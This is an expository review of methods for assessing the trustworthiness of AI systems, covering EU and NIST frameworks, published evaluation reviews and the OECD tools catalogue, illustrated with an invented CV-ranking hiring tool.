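# Methods for Assessing the Trustworthiness of AI Systems: Conceptual, Manual, Semi-Automated and Automated

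## What a trustworthiness assessment is and who carries it out

A trustworthiness assessment is a structured judgement about whether an AI system deserves to be relied on for a particular use. The assessor breaks trustworthiness into properties such as fairness, robustness and transparency, gathers evidence on each, and decides whether that evidence is good enough for that use. The result depends on the use as much as on the system, so a language model that drafts internal emails well enough may be far from good enough to help decide who gets a job interview.

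In an invented example, a vendor builds a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs. The tool uses a language model licensed from another company, which the vendor tunes on records of past hiring decisions. An employer buys the tool and gives it a job description and several hundred CVs. The tool sorts the applicants by score, and a recruiter reads from the top until there are enough people to interview. A low rank therefore amounts to a rejection, though not a formal one. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known precedent, in which Amazon had realised by 2015 that its own recruitment software did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, treats hiring as a high-risk use and attaches strict duties to it.

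### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people hold towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, and of the people and institutions behind it, that would justify that attitude. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, makes roughly this distinction and adds that trustworthiness influences trust without fully determining it. People can therefore distrust a reliable system or trust a poor one. Our recruiter might come to trust the CV tool because the interface is clean and the top ten candidates always look plausible, but neither fact shows whether the tool has placed better candidates at rank 200.

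Automation researchers use the term "trust calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes two ways calibration can fail: people who trust a system too much over-rely on it, and people who trust it too little leave a useful tool unused. A survey of users can't reveal either mistake by itself, because it measures their trust but not the system's trustworthiness.

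Much published work measures people's trust in an AI system but reports the result as the system's trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that the field conflates the two. Some of the papers relied on rating scales or on how often participants' answers agreed with the AI's, while others computed technical scores for the system itself. The review found no explicit attempt at verification or validation in 34 of the papers. Five of the other nine used surveys, which also record what people think.

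McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *Ethical AI Governance*, found the same practice in their review of evaluation methods. The questionnaires they classified under "trust and safety" typically asked users how much they trusted various AI systems, and two of the studies reported that users' trust rose with transparency. Such a rise reflects persuasion as much as quality. A vendor could raise recruiters' trust by adding a friendly explanation beside each CV score, without changing any ranking.

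The terminology is confusing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that perceived trust can mislead because users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is, yet it uses "actual trust" to mean trustworthiness.

User studies are still useful. Only a study of recruiters using the tool can show whether they defer too readily to its rankings. But the study also needs an independent measure of how good the rankings are to judge whether that deference is justified. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate both actual and perceived trustworthiness and to find valid ways of comparing them. They say nobody yet knows how to make that comparison with concrete measures.

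### The seven requirements

Most European work on the subject starts from one list of properties. It comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an independent panel, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, presented in April 2019 after a consultation on a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The panel held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements:

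- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep proper control over the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: those responsible protect personal data, look after its quality and allow only legitimate access to it.
- Transparency: people know they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and can get an explanation suited to them.
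- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all, whatever their disability.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people at large, future generations included, and does not do so at the environment's expense.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and people it harms can obtain redress.

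The European list is fairly representative of what others have proposed. Papademas and colleagues compared it with ten earlier reviews of AI ethics principles, the largest covering 200 documents, and found a counterpart for each of its seven entries. The main omission was professional responsibility, which scored high in the reviews but has no entry of its own in the list. This agreement is only about headings, however. One of the ten reviews, by Franzke, examined 70 sets of guidelines and concluded that they largely ignore how to apply principles when technology is actually used.

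The expert group attached an assessment list to its guidelines and invited organisations to try it between June and December 2019. In July 2020 it published a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7*, the law firm's copy of an explanatory paragraph from the opening of the AI Act, states that common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. The AI Act's *Recital 27* lists all seven but describes them as non-binding principles, separate from the Act's legal requirements. A company therefore doesn't break the law merely by failing one of the seven, though it can by failing a legal duty that overlaps with them. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*,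 give examples of such duties: providers of high-risk systems must document their metrics and thresholds for accuracy and robustness, potential discriminatory impacts, foreseeable risks to health and safety, and defences against attacks such as data poisoning.

For the CV tool, human agency and oversight requires that the recruiter have enough information to disagree with a ranking, and the time and authority to act on the disagreement. For robustness, an assessor checks whether the same CV gets the same score twice, whether a change of layout moves an applicant down the list, and whether an applicant can move up by hiding text in the file. For privacy, the assessor asks whose past applications the vendor used for tuning, and who can read the new ones and for how long. Transparency means telling applicants that software ranks them, and being able to tell a rejected applicant what counted.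 Fairness depends on whether comparably qualified women and men, or older and younger applicants, end up in comparable places, and whether a career gap caused by illness moves a CV far down the list. For societal well-being, the assessor considers that the same people may be shut out everywhere if most firms in a trade buy the same tool, and that running the model uses energy. Accountability requires a named person who answers for bad rankings, records from which an auditor can reconstruct them, and a way for applicants to challenge the result.

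These demands can conflict. For example, to compare the ranks of different ethnic groups, the assessor needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive information that a privacy-minded employer would rather not collect.

### The parts of an assessment

Engineers were checking things against stated requirements long before anyone worried about AI. They call this conformity assessment, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for it, defines it as a demonstration "that specified requirements are fulfilled". According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, an assessor examines an object against specified requirements, gathers evidence such as a test report, decides whether the evidence shows that the requirements are met, and may then issue a statement saying so. An AI assessment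 has the same five parts: an object, a criterion, evidence, a decision rule and an assessor.

The object of an assessment is what the verdict is about, which may be a model, a whole system or an organisation. With AI, it is easy to misidentify. In our example, the model is the tuned language model that produces the scores. The system also includes the software that extracts text from the CVs, the screen that shows the ranking, and the way the recruiter works with it. The organisation is the vendor, including its procedures for testing and handling complaints. Findings about one of these don't automatically apply to another. The model may score clean text even-handedly while the system garbles every two-column CV. A vendor with admirable procedures can still sell a bad tool, so a certificate for its management system doesn't show that the tool is good.

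A criterion is a condition specific enough to check, and the seven requirements are too broad for that. A tester can't directly check that "the tool should be fair", but can prepare two CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name and check that they receive the same score. Specific criteria can leave something out, however. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord and not the heating element, and so doesn't establish that the pot is safe. Similarly, fairness criteria that cover sex but not age don't establish that the tool is fair.

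An assessor can gather evidence by testing, inspection or auditing. In ISO/IEC's terms, testing determines characteristics by a set procedure, inspection can draw on professional judgement, and auditing means obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively against the criteria. An assessor of the CV tool might run those paired CVs through it, read the vendor's description of its training data, and check the complaint records against the complaints policy.

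The decision rule turns the evidence into a verdict. For a water pipe, another of the primer's examples, a standard can state the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it. AI assessors rarely have such a clear standard. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about how much trustworthiness a given performance or explainability score represents, so somebody has to choose the pass mark and decide how to weigh a good result on one criterion against a bad result on another. According to ISO/IEC, audit criteria are set before the work begins. It makes sense to set the pass mark then too, because an employer who picks it after seeing the results can pass almost any tool.

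A verdict can also become outdated. In the international vocabulary, repeating assessment activities to keep an earlier statement valid is called surveillance. The CV tool will need it because a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight without changing anything the recruiter sees.

### Kinds of assessor and what they can see

According to Carnahan and Phelps, the value of an assessment depends partly on the assessor's impartiality, consistency and competence. ISO/IEC classify assessors by their relation to the object being assessed. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the assessor is the organisation that provides the object or is itself the object. The assessment is still first-party if the organisation hires an outside consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. A second-party assessment is carried out by or for somebody with a user's interest in the object,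 typically a customer, though ISO/IEC also include consumer groups and regulators that protect consumers. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

The employer in our example can fall into either of the first two groups. It acts as a customer when it examines the vendor's tool before buying, and it assesses itself when it examines its own hiring process, which now includes the tool. This is why deployers as well as developers can use ALTAI as a self-assessment list.

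The name of the resulting statement also depends on who makes the assessment. A provider that vouches for its own product issues a declaration, and only a third party can issue a certification. Neither is by itself a legal guarantee.

An assessor should ideally have both independence and access to the system, but more independent assessors tend to have less access. Black-box access, the most limited kind, lets the assessor only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the assessor can also inspect the model's internal workings. A further kind, sometimes called outside-the-box access, covers material around the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

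The CV vendor normally has the most information and access, but it licensed its language model from another company and may know little about the training data. McCormack and Bendechache report that organisations filling in questionnaires similarly struggled with questions about external data. The employer usually gets the tool's interface, whatever documents the vendor provides, and anything else it negotiated in the contract. It also knows whom the recruiters interviewed, whom they hired, and how those people turned out, which the vendor may not. A third-party assessor depends on the vendor, the employer or the law for access. That access can range from full access under a confidentiality agreement to an ordinary user account.

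McCormack and Bendechache describe the evaluation of trustworthy AI as primarily dependent on self-assessment, and the most common industry tools they found were questionnaires that organisations answer about themselves. There are decent reasons for this, including cost and access. But the organisation that knows most about a system often also stands to lose sales if the result is bad, and Mehrotra and colleagues think commercial providers are unlikely to volunteer signs of mediocre trustworthiness to their customers. ANSI, the American standards institute, considers third-party testing appropriate where, among other things, the risks of non-compliance are high, as they seem to be for a tool that helps decide who gets work.

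Independence doesn't make up for poor access, though. An outside tester with only a user account could send the CV tool thousands of paired applications and show convincingly that it marks down one group. It would be much harder for the tester to tell whether the fault lay in the licensed model, the past hiring decisions or the text extraction, and so what the vendor should fix. Finding no bias would be weaker evidence still, since the test would cover only the kinds of CV the tester thought to send.

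## The four classes of assessment method

In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache sorted published assessment methods into four classes. With a manual method, an assessor of the CV tool could fill in a questionnaire about it. With an automated method, the assessor could run software that compares men's and women's ranks. With a semi-automated method, software would produce the figures and the assessor would decide what they mean. Conceptual methods are proposals that nobody has yet worked out or tested.

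The literature review began with a Google Scholar search for papers on machine learning, trust and evaluation. Two researchers independently screened titles and then abstracts, which left 380 papers, and they found 12 more by following citations. Of these 392, they kept the 34 that contributed to their core findings. They also sorted the papers into four topics: fairness and compliance, transparency, risk and accountability, and trust and safety. These topics are coarser than the EU's seven requirements, and privacy, human oversight and environmental well-being have no topic of their own.

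### What each class contains

Conceptual methods, by definition, "do not provide implementation details or are not tested and validated". Many are ambitious in scope. For example, Um and colleagues proposed a framework in which one component extracts data, another computes trust metrics from it, and a third manages areas such as risk, fairness and data privacy. McCormack and Bendechache find that such frameworks can be holistic but can also lack detail.

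The manual class consists mostly of questionnaires, of which ALTAI is the best known. Landers and Behrend's fairness audit has twelve components. Six cover how the model is built, from data collection to performance, and three cover how people relate to its decisions. The last three cover the wider setting of cultural context, respect and research design. Questionnaires can assess matters like these, for which no formula exists, but they take a lot of time to answer.

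In an automated method, software computes a score from predefined metrics. The method in one of the papers calculates gender bias in a language model from differences in the probabilities the model assigns to particular sentences. Automation makes evaluation consistent, but it requires a defined metric, and many aspects of trustworthiness have none. For instance, no standard calculation shows whether a rejected applicant has a real chance of getting a bad ranking corrected.

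Semi-automated methods automate some steps but need a person for others, often to set a threshold or settle a trade-off between metrics. In Sharma and Wehrheim's fairness tester, a person writes an assumption and an assertion, and the software generates inputs that satisfy the assumption but violate the assertion. In the paired-CV test of the hiring tool, the assumption would be that the two CVs differ only in the first name, and the assertion would be that they receive the same score.

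The papers that McCormack and Bendechache discuss under each heading, leaving out those they cite only as background, divide as follows:

| Class | Fairness and compliance | Transparency | Risk and accountability | Trust and safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Manual | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Automated | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Semi-automated | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
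| Total | 17 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 37 |

One automated method scores both privacy and fairness and appears under two topics, so the 37 entries represent 36 papers. That is still two more than the 34 they say they kept, and they don't mark which papers those are.

Conceptual methods are the most common, which McCormack and Bendechache take as a sign that the field is immature. Fairness accounts for 10 of the 13 automated and semi-automated entries, which they attribute to the established metrics in fairness research. Methods that cover several areas, or less researched areas, are mostly conceptual or manual. They also found that evaluators in similar industries who used similar methods still chose different criteria and metrics.

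They conclude that even for fairness, a person has to decide what counts as fair in each use. Software can calculate whether the CV tool puts equal shares of male and female applicants in the top fifty, and whether it does so among qualified applicants. The same ranking can pass one test and fail the other, and software can't determine which test the employer should use.

McCormack and Bendechache go further and call semi-automated evaluation preferable. The evidence for that is thinner and consists largely of researchers' proposals and people's stated preferences, such as an interview study in which clinicians preferred to keep a human involved. They cite no experiment that applied an automated and a semi-automated method to the same system to see which gave the better verdict.

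### Where the classes overlap

"Conceptual" describes how mature a method is, while the other three labels describe how much of the work people do. A method can therefore be both conceptual and automated, as one of the listed methods is. *An End-To-End Machine Learning Pipeline That Ensures Fairness Policies* (Shaikh, Varshney and colleagues, 2017) proposes software that would read policy documents written in ordinary language, such as court rulings, and identify the attributes that a decision must not depend on. The software would match these attributes to the fields in a dataset, change a sensitive field to see whether the output changed, and log the results on a blockchain so that anyone could later prove compliance or a violation.

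Shaikh and colleagues meant nearly all of this to run automatically, but they proposed only an architecture. *Extracting Fairness Policies from Legal Documents* (2018), a later attempt at one part of the problem, points out that they gave no methods or concrete solutions for the individual components. McCormack and Bendechache therefore class the proposal as conceptual.

A finished version might not belong in the automated class either. Shaikh and colleagues thought the check would be easiest where the data sit in labelled fields and the system declares which fields it uses. They thought it would be hardest where free text is fed into an opaque model, such as a language model that reads CVs. There, they expected the user to work out what information the model uses and enter it by hand. The design is therefore conceptual because nobody had built it, but a finished version would be automated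 for a table of loan applicants and semi-automated for a folder of CVs.

The review itself gives another proposal two labels. Buenfil, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, suggested that machines could learn ethical behaviour from social media data that people had curated. McCormack and Bendechache list this as conceptual and later cite it as an example of a semi-automated approach, and both descriptions are reasonable.

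A third paper, *Fairness Audit of Machine Learning Models with Confidential Computing* (Park, Kim and Lim, 2022), also appears among the conceptual methods. This seems to be a plain misfiling, because the paper presents a system that was built and run on five real datasets. The system audits a model's fairness inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor seals off from the rest of the computer. A regulator can therefore test a company's model without seeing its code or parameters, and the people who supply the test data can keep that data private.

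The enclave added between 6.4% and 9.5% to the time needed to compute the fairness metrics on the two largest datasets, and about 25% on the smallest. These timings show that the audit is practical, but not whether its verdicts are right. Because the method has a working implementation and measured results, it doesn't meet the review's definition of conceptual. It may not be fully automated either, since Park and colleagues leave the regulator to decide, under its own policy, which metric values count as fair.

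Two other entries probably shouldn't be in the table. In *A Neural Network-Based Trust Management System for Edge Devices*, Alhussain, Kurdi and Altoaimy (2019) trained a neural network to spot malicious users of file-sharing networks, which uses AI to assess users rather than assessing an AI system. McCormack and Bendechache describe the other entry as a practical questionnaire for detecting bias, but its source is a tutorial at the data-mining conference KDD (2021), whose outline covers preparing unbiased data, training on biased data and debiasing a trained model.

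These corrections do not change the main findings. Conceptual methods are still the largest class, and most of the automated work is still about fairness. The counts in cells with few entries are much less reliable. Without the file-sharing paper, the only automated entry under trust and safety is the privacy and fairness method, which already appears under fairness.

The border between automated and semi-automated methods is also blurred. McCormack and Bendechache describe IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, two toolkits for measuring and reducing bias, as evaluating models "without human intervention". Yet they cite a study by Harris on age bias in CV screening, which found that reducing the bias with either toolkit took significant human effort. Perhaps only the measuring is automatic, and even that requires somebody to choose the metric. An employer who runs a toolkit on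 its default settings leaves that choice to the toolkit's developers.

It would be clearer to record maturity separately from the division of labour, because the four labels let a vendor report only one of them. A vendor that advertises an "automated fairness audit" of its CV tool should then have to state whether the audit exists and has been tested, and which decisions people still make in it.

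The sample has limits too. McCormack and Bendechache used one search engine and don't give their search string. If the string required a word like "trust", it would have missed papers that test models for bias or robustness but don't use that word. With 36 papers in sixteen cells, a cell may be empty just because the search missed relevant papers. The review also stops in 2024. Judging by its descriptions, only three of the papers concern language models or other foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), and none concerns agents built on them.

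### Two other ways of sorting

A much larger collection, the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The catalogue has three categories. Technical tools, such as software for detecting bias, deal with the system itself. Procedural tools give guidance on process and include governance frameworks, risk management methods and codes of conduct. Educational tools train or inform the people who build, use or are affected by AI. These categories largely follow a framework from the OECD's earlier *Tools for trustworthy AI* (2021).

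This scheme classifies tools by type, regardless of their maturity or who makes the decisions. A bias toolkit is technical whether or not a person has to choose the threshold. The categories can also overlap. In August 2026 the OECD listed a company-wide risk management framework as technical, procedural and educational.

Many of the entries aren't assessment methods. The OECD's definition of a tool covers almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, and in practice the OECD lists even more than that. The same August listing included software that looks for anomalies in the water use of Amazon's buildings. It also included the Australian government's internal AI platform twice, once as technical and once as educational.

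*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, July 2026) analyses the catalogue as it stood on 17 July 2025, when it held 938 tools. These included 24 trust or quality marks, which are labels that an organisation can earn by meeting set criteria. The paper covers every entry and counts how many the OECD had tagged with each objective and each type of tool. For the marks, it also counts the stages of development covered, the intended users, the skills required and the benefits promised.

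Transparency had the most tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability had few tools of any type, whether technical, procedural or educational. Educational tools were the least common type overall. The trust marks mostly covered testing and operation, with much less on planning and data collection, when faults such as biased data are still easy to fix. Their main intended users were data scientists, developers and business leaders, rather than regulators or the public.

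Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without recoding them. The OECD automatically collects popular projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and has ChatGPT assign fields such as the objective, which people then review. Explainability is particularly easy to mislabel because the line between it and transparency is vague. Some of the gap between these two objectives, one the best supplied with tools and the other among the worst, could therefore come from mislabeling. The shortage of security tools may also partly reflect where security engineers publish their work. The near-absence of sustainability tools is easier to believe, since Papademas and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found ethics guidelines also neglect sustainability.

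The number of tools also doesn't measure their quality. One good method for measuring a model's energy use might be enough, and fifty fairness toolkits could all share a defect. The OECD checks submissions for accuracy but doesn't endorse the tools.

Fairness is well covered in both the catalogue and the 2024 review, but the two seem to conflict over transparency. Transparency has the most tools in the catalogue, many of them technical, yet McCormack and Bendechache found no automated or semi-automated method for it. This is probably because the catalogue includes tools that make a system more transparent, for instance by documenting where its data came from, whereas the review looked for ways to evaluate how transparent a system is. A vendor can easily find software to help document its CV tool, but a person still has to judge whether the documents give an applicant or an auditor enough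 information.

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas et al., 2025) uses a simpler division, between methods that start from ethical principles and methods that start from metrics. Those that start from principles, such as ALTAI and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, consider a system's social side as well as its technical side but often lack a precise way to quantify what they find. Those that start from metrics produce numbers, but each covers a narrow part of trustworthiness. AI Fairness 360 covers bias, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers resistance to deliberate attacks, and UQ360 covers how much confidence a prediction deserves.

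This division roughly matches the finding that broad methods tend to be conceptual or manual, while automated ones measure a few technical properties, but it handles mixed cases badly. For example, the Foundation Model Transparency Index is a manual questionnaire, but its 100 indicators yield a score. Semi-automated methods are also mixed, because they combine a metric with a person's judgement of what it should mean.

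The trade-off between breadth and precision is probably the 2025 paper's most useful point for an employer choosing how to assess the CV tool. ALTAI would prompt questions about all seven requirements, including whether recruiters can overrule the ranking in practice, but it wouldn't measure how far women rank below comparably qualified men. A fairness toolkit could measure that gap, given the right data, but it wouldn't provide any information about the recruiters.

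## Conceptual frameworks: from principles to criteria

A conceptual framework sets out what to ask and what to calculate, which has to be decided before tools such as ALTAI and the fairness toolkits can provide ready-made questions and formulas. It breaks a broad principle, such as one of the EU's seven requirements, into criteria that a system can meet or fail. For each criterion, the framework specifies an observable indicator of whether the system meets it, and then the evidence needed to decide.

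### From a principle to evidence

In their survey of evaluation criteria, a companion to their review of methods, McCormack and Bendechache divide transparency into transparency about the data, the model and the outcome. An assessor of the CV tool could carry each part through the remaining steps like this:

| Part | Criterion | Indicator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The vendor discloses which hiring records it used for tuning and how it cleaned them | The documentation gives a source, dates and cleaning steps for every dataset | The documentation, and a sample of records to compare with it |
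| Model | The vendor can justify its choice of language model | A record of the alternatives it tried and their results | The test reports, and a rerun of one comparison |
| Outcome | A rejected applicant can learn what lowered their rank | The share of stated reasons that really affected the score | Reruns of the same CVs without the stated weakness |

Suppose an employer tells an applicant that a missing certificate was the main reason for their low rank. To check this, the assessor adds the certificate to the CV and has the system score it again. If the score barely changes, the stated reason was wrong, however clearly the employer worded it. The assessor still needs a pass threshold, such as nine out of ten stated reasons being true.

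Most published frameworks define criteria but go no further. McCormack and Bendechache found no metric for outcome transparency, and the two transparency frameworks they recommend as starting points consist mainly of high-level questions. ISO (2020) surveyed ways of assessing trustworthiness but treated specifying levels of trustworthiness as out of scope. If the employer had to meet only the criterion, it could send every rejected applicant the same letter, saying that other candidates matched the job description more closely.

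Some published principles can't be used as assessment criteria. In 2019 the engineering association IEEE recommended that autonomous systems have "a high level of transparency", including traceability and intelligible operation. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that nobody could certify a system against that recommendation. A separate IEEE project, P7001, aimed to define levels of transparency that an assessor could measure and test.

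### Which requirements have metrics

For the companion survey, McCormack and Bendechache started with 971 papers and ended with 63 publications, 14 of which they found by following citations. They mapped the criteria in these publications to the EU's seven requirements. Fairness had by far the most metrics, technical robustness and safety had several, and privacy and transparency had a handful each. They found no metrics for human oversight, accountability, or societal and environmental well-being.

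Some of the few metrics don't fit their heading well. For data transparency, the survey lists the proportion of a dataset that is accurate and a ratio describing how varied its sources are. Both describe the quality of the data, so a vendor could score well on them without disclosing anything.

The literature has only qualitative criteria for human oversight. They include whether users have had adequate training, whether somebody has defined when a person must step in, and whether a person can stop the system altogether. These are easy to apply to the CV tool. Recruiters would need training on what the score leaves out, a rule such as reading every CV within five points of the cut-off, and a way to switch the ranking off.

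Finding an indicator that shows whether the oversight works is harder. The rate at which recruiters overrule the ranking is ambiguous, because a low rate could mean either that the rankings are good or that nobody checks them. An assessor could distinguish these cases by planting a few plainly wrong rankings and counting how many the recruiters catch.

Under the accountability criteria, an assessor can similarly ask whether an auditor could identify and separately examine each step of a decision, or whether staff can report concerns anonymously. Even fairness is only partly covered by established metrics, since McCormack and Bendechache found none for accessibility or for the involvement of affected people in the design.

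The survey's ranking of the requirements partly reflects its search string, which contained "bias", "fairness", "explainability" and "transparency", but not "privacy", "robustness", "safety" or "sustainability". Privacy probably has more metrics than the survey suggests. The survey describes differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a system's output can reveal about any one person, as widely researched and deployed. The finding of no metrics for well-being is also too strong, since the survey's worked example on mortgage lending suggests counting a model's arithmetic operations to estimate its use of computing resources. The gaps in metrics for oversight and accountability are more plausible, because both depend on what people do around the system.

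McCormack and Bendechache also noticed that researchers typically devised metrics to show that their own technique worked, often without explaining the choice or considering alternatives. Such a metric may suit the technique better than the requirement it is meant to measure.

### A process for organisations

The best-known American framework leaves the choice of metrics to its users. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

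- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

At the launch of the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's director Laurie Locascio said that it would help organisations that had committed to AI principles "to convert those principles into practice" (Nextgov, *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework*, 2023). The framework does this through four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

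Under "govern", the employer in our example would decide who is responsible for the CV tool, how much risk it will accept, and how it deals with suppliers. This function applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, while the other three can apply to a particular system. Under "map", the employer would describe the jobs it uses the tool for, the people the rankings affect, and third-party components, including the language model the vendor licensed. Under "measure", it would choose and run tests. Under "manage", it would rank the risks it found and act on them, perhaps by withdrawing the tool from one type of job.

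NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, but *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a set order. Organisations can also write a profile, which adapts the framework to one use according to their requirements, resources and risk tolerance. A hospital and a recruiter can therefore use the same framework, but two employers can also use it to assess the same CV tool, choose different tests and pass marks, and reach opposite conclusions. As of late 2026, NIST is revising this first version.

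### Choosing and monitoring a model

Some conceptual proposals concern a narrower decision. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) considers which model should advise clinicians on when to take a patient off a ventilator. It compares the candidates on a spider diagram with one axis for each of six dimensions, which shows any loss of explainability alongside a gain in performance.

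Jia and colleagues chose a neural network over simpler models that are easier to inspect, and used explanation tools to recover some of the lost insight. They then used the explanations as evidence in a safety argument, though only a partial one.

Explainability doesn't always require sacrificing performance. According to *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a simple model sometimes performs as well as a complex one, and is then generally the better choice. If the complex model is clearly better, a developer can add explanations afterwards, but an explanation that is easy to understand may not reflect the model faithfully.

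Critics of explainability argue that medicine should not give up any accuracy for it, since doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) rejects the analogy because medical tools already require different levels of understanding, and recommends deciding case by case. That seems right, but it leaves open how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. The spider diagram doesn't settle this either. Most of its dimensions have no metric, so people must judge where to place the models on those axes, and nobody had used the model in operation.

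The method would be harder to apply to the CV tool. To decide whether a language model's opacity is justified, the vendor would need to know how much better the model ranks applicants than a simple points system does. That is hard to measure because an employer only learns how the people it hires perform, not how rejected applicants would have performed.

Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Management for Artificial Intelligence*, address systems already in operation, where unexpected behaviour and errors can appear at any time. Their framework has three components, which extract data, compute metrics and manage risk. For the CV tool, the first could collect scores each day, the second could compare them with last month's, and the third could alert the employer to a sudden shift. This might catch an unannounced change of language model, which a yearly review would miss for months.

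Computing the metrics is the difficult part because it requires formulas. Many exist for fairness, but the companion survey found none for oversight or accountability, and reserving a place for those metrics in the architecture doesn't supply the missing formulas.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Fisher and colleagues start with the evidence instead. They compare five software verification methods by how formal each one is, whether it covers every possible behaviour, and whether it works while the system runs.

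| Method | How it works | Covers every behaviour? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Software explores every state that a logical model of the system can reach, and returns a step-by-step counterexample if one breaks the requirement | Yes, within the model | A wrong model or requirement gives a worthless result |
| Theorem proving | A person constructs a proof that the system meets its requirements, and software checks it | Yes, within the model | In 2020 it took more expertise than any other method |
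| Static analysis | Software looks for common bugs in the code without running it | No | It can't detect that working code does the wrong job |
| Runtime verification | A monitor checks the current run against a formal requirement | No | It can detect a violation only once it has happened |
| Testing | Testers run a sample of cases | No | It can't show that bad behaviour never occurs |

Engineers have used model checking on air traffic control and wheel brakes, where they can state precisely what must never happen. Both exhaustive methods require such a statement and knowledge of how the system works. A vendor has neither for a language model meant to rank people fairly. The vendor could still use a runtime monitor for simple rules, such as checking that every CV in the folder receives a score. But it can only test for fairness, for example with the paired CVs, and testing can't prove that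 a name never affects the tool's output.

Fisher and colleagues also divide an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers. Reactions are low-level responses to the environment, rules govern normal situations, and principles guide the system when it may have to break a rule, such as when a car crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid an obstacle. The evidence is thinnest for principles, where a few researchers had applied formal methods but Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposal for testing.

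One proposal for deciding what to verify is to look at how people qualify for the same work. A flying examiner, for example, tests both skill and knowledge of the rules. These tests don't always transfer to software, which could memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them. Licensing also leaves out qualities that people are assumed to have, such as common sense. The approach suits aircraft better than recruitment, where there is usually no licence to start from.

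### Breadth, vocabulary and testing

The best argument for conceptual work is that it raises questions that nobody can yet answer by measurement. For example, an employer who started with a fairness toolkit would not come across the question of whether applicants can challenge their rank.

Frameworks can also give assessors a shared vocabulary, although this works less well in practice. The EU's transparency requirement covers both telling applicants that software ranks them and explaining their rank, whereas NIST lists explainability separately. Two reports on the "transparency" of the same CV tool may therefore cover different things. ISO/IEC 12792, a 2025 standard, is meant to fix this with a common taxonomy of the information people might need about an AI system, according to *International Standards on AI*, a list from the International Organisation of Legal Metrology (OIML).

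Principles also change meaning as people restate them. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) omits safety from NIST's characteristics and changes the last one to "Fairness with zero negative biases". NIST refers to managing harmful bias, which an employer might achieve, but no hiring process, human or automated, is likely to have zero negative biases.

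The main argument against these frameworks is that hardly anyone has tested whether they work. The section on effectiveness in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes expected benefits, not measured results. More recent proposals have the same weakness. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) sets out a framework for Britain's health service, but the study had no human participants, so it provides no evidence that clinicians would make safer decisions with it.

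An untested framework is also easy to satisfy on paper. An employer could appoint a responsible manager, describe the CV tool, run one easy test and file a plan for dealing with the risks. It would then have done something under each of NIST's four functions without changing how the tool ranks applicants.

At least one conceptual proposal has been tried. In 2019, Lee suggested that lenders compare algorithms by their trade-offs, such as total benefit against inequality, rather than by a single definition of fairness. Two years later, Lee and Floridi applied the idea to mortgage lending. They scored five algorithms on equality of opportunity, which roughly means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and on five other metrics of fairness and accuracy. McCormack and Bendechache report that none of the existing fairness metrics suited the case, so Lee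 and Floridi built a new one from them. McCormack and Bendechache class the 2019 proposal as conceptual and its application as semi-automated, because people still had to choose the trade-off.

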